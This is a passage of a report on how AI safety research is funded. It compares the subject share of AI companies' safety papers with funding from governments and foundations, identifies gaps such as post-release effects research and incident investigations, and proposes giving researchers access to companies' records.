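*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by subject 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The table compares the main subjects with examples of funding from outside the companies. The remaining papers covered three smaller subjects.

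| Subject | Share of company safety papers | Example of outside funding |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 39% | NSF: $800,000 for automatic measures of language model safety |
| Interpretability | 24% | NSF: $9 million for a research platform |
| Robustness | 13% | NSF: part of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | The US and UK institutes |
| Systems designed to be provably safe | 3% | ARIA: £59 million |
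| Models given a known fault so that researchers can study it | 1% | No dedicated programme known |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | Joint call by ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% | Coefficient Giving: over $70 million recommended for Redwood |

The largest category, training on human feedback, fits the generalisation about companies. Researchers first developed it as a safety method, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company that improves it gets both benefits. Interpretability fits less well, because customers cannot easily see its benefits. Strauss and colleagues think concern about human extinction shaped companies' research alongside commercial motives.

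These counts are now old, and companies may have done unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues predicted that research on provably safe systems, interactions between AI systems, and models with deliberate faults would progress slowly without outside support. Public bodies and foundations have since supported the first two, so outside funders can evidently fill gaps that companies leave. Google DeepMind's part in the joint call is a small exception to the idea that companies avoid research without an obvious use in products.

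For governments, the generalisation fits the US centre and most of the UK institute's testing, but it fits university grants less well. The first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants went mostly to work on robots and other physical systems, and Canadian money has gone to Indigenous data sovereignty. The UK-led Alignment Project funds long-term theory, although companies and foundations also contribute to the project.

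There is less evidence on foundations because no full count of their safety grants by subject is available. Coefficient Giving's large grants for alignment and control fit the pattern. But the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers young people and cybersecurity, and three other foundations funded the study by Strauss and colleagues, who criticise the focus on catastrophic risk. In such comparisons, "foundations" often means Coefficient Giving and a few donors with similar concerns.

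### Research that nobody funds well

The clearest gap is research on how AI systems affect people after release. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

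| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to false answers and coding errors as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. This would fit a preference for problems that annoy their customers. But commercial motives cannot explain why universities also published so little on these subjects. Universities lack the data because companies hold the records of real use, which could become evidence against the companies in court.

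The study relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some papers. It also excluded system cards, in which companies sometimes report tests of persuasion. Of the papers it did find about effects on behaviour, none dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. Governments that concentrate on security and donors who concentrate on catastrophe have little reason to fill this gap.

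More grants would not help much without access to companies' records. Strauss and colleagues suggest different levels of access. University researchers would get limited samples with protection for users' privacy, approved auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return for sharing. This would need legislation, because a company that opened its records voluntarily would face lawsuits that its competitors avoided.

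The causes of AI incidents are another neglected subject. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Three people working for four weeks would cost about $250,000, at the $1 million a year assumed earlier for a company researcher. Computing credits like those METR used would bring the total to about $650,000 per investigation. Ten investigations a year would cost $6.5 million, which is less than the US centre's yearly maximum. A legislature could easily afford that, but the investigators would also need a legal right to see the evidence and publish what they found.
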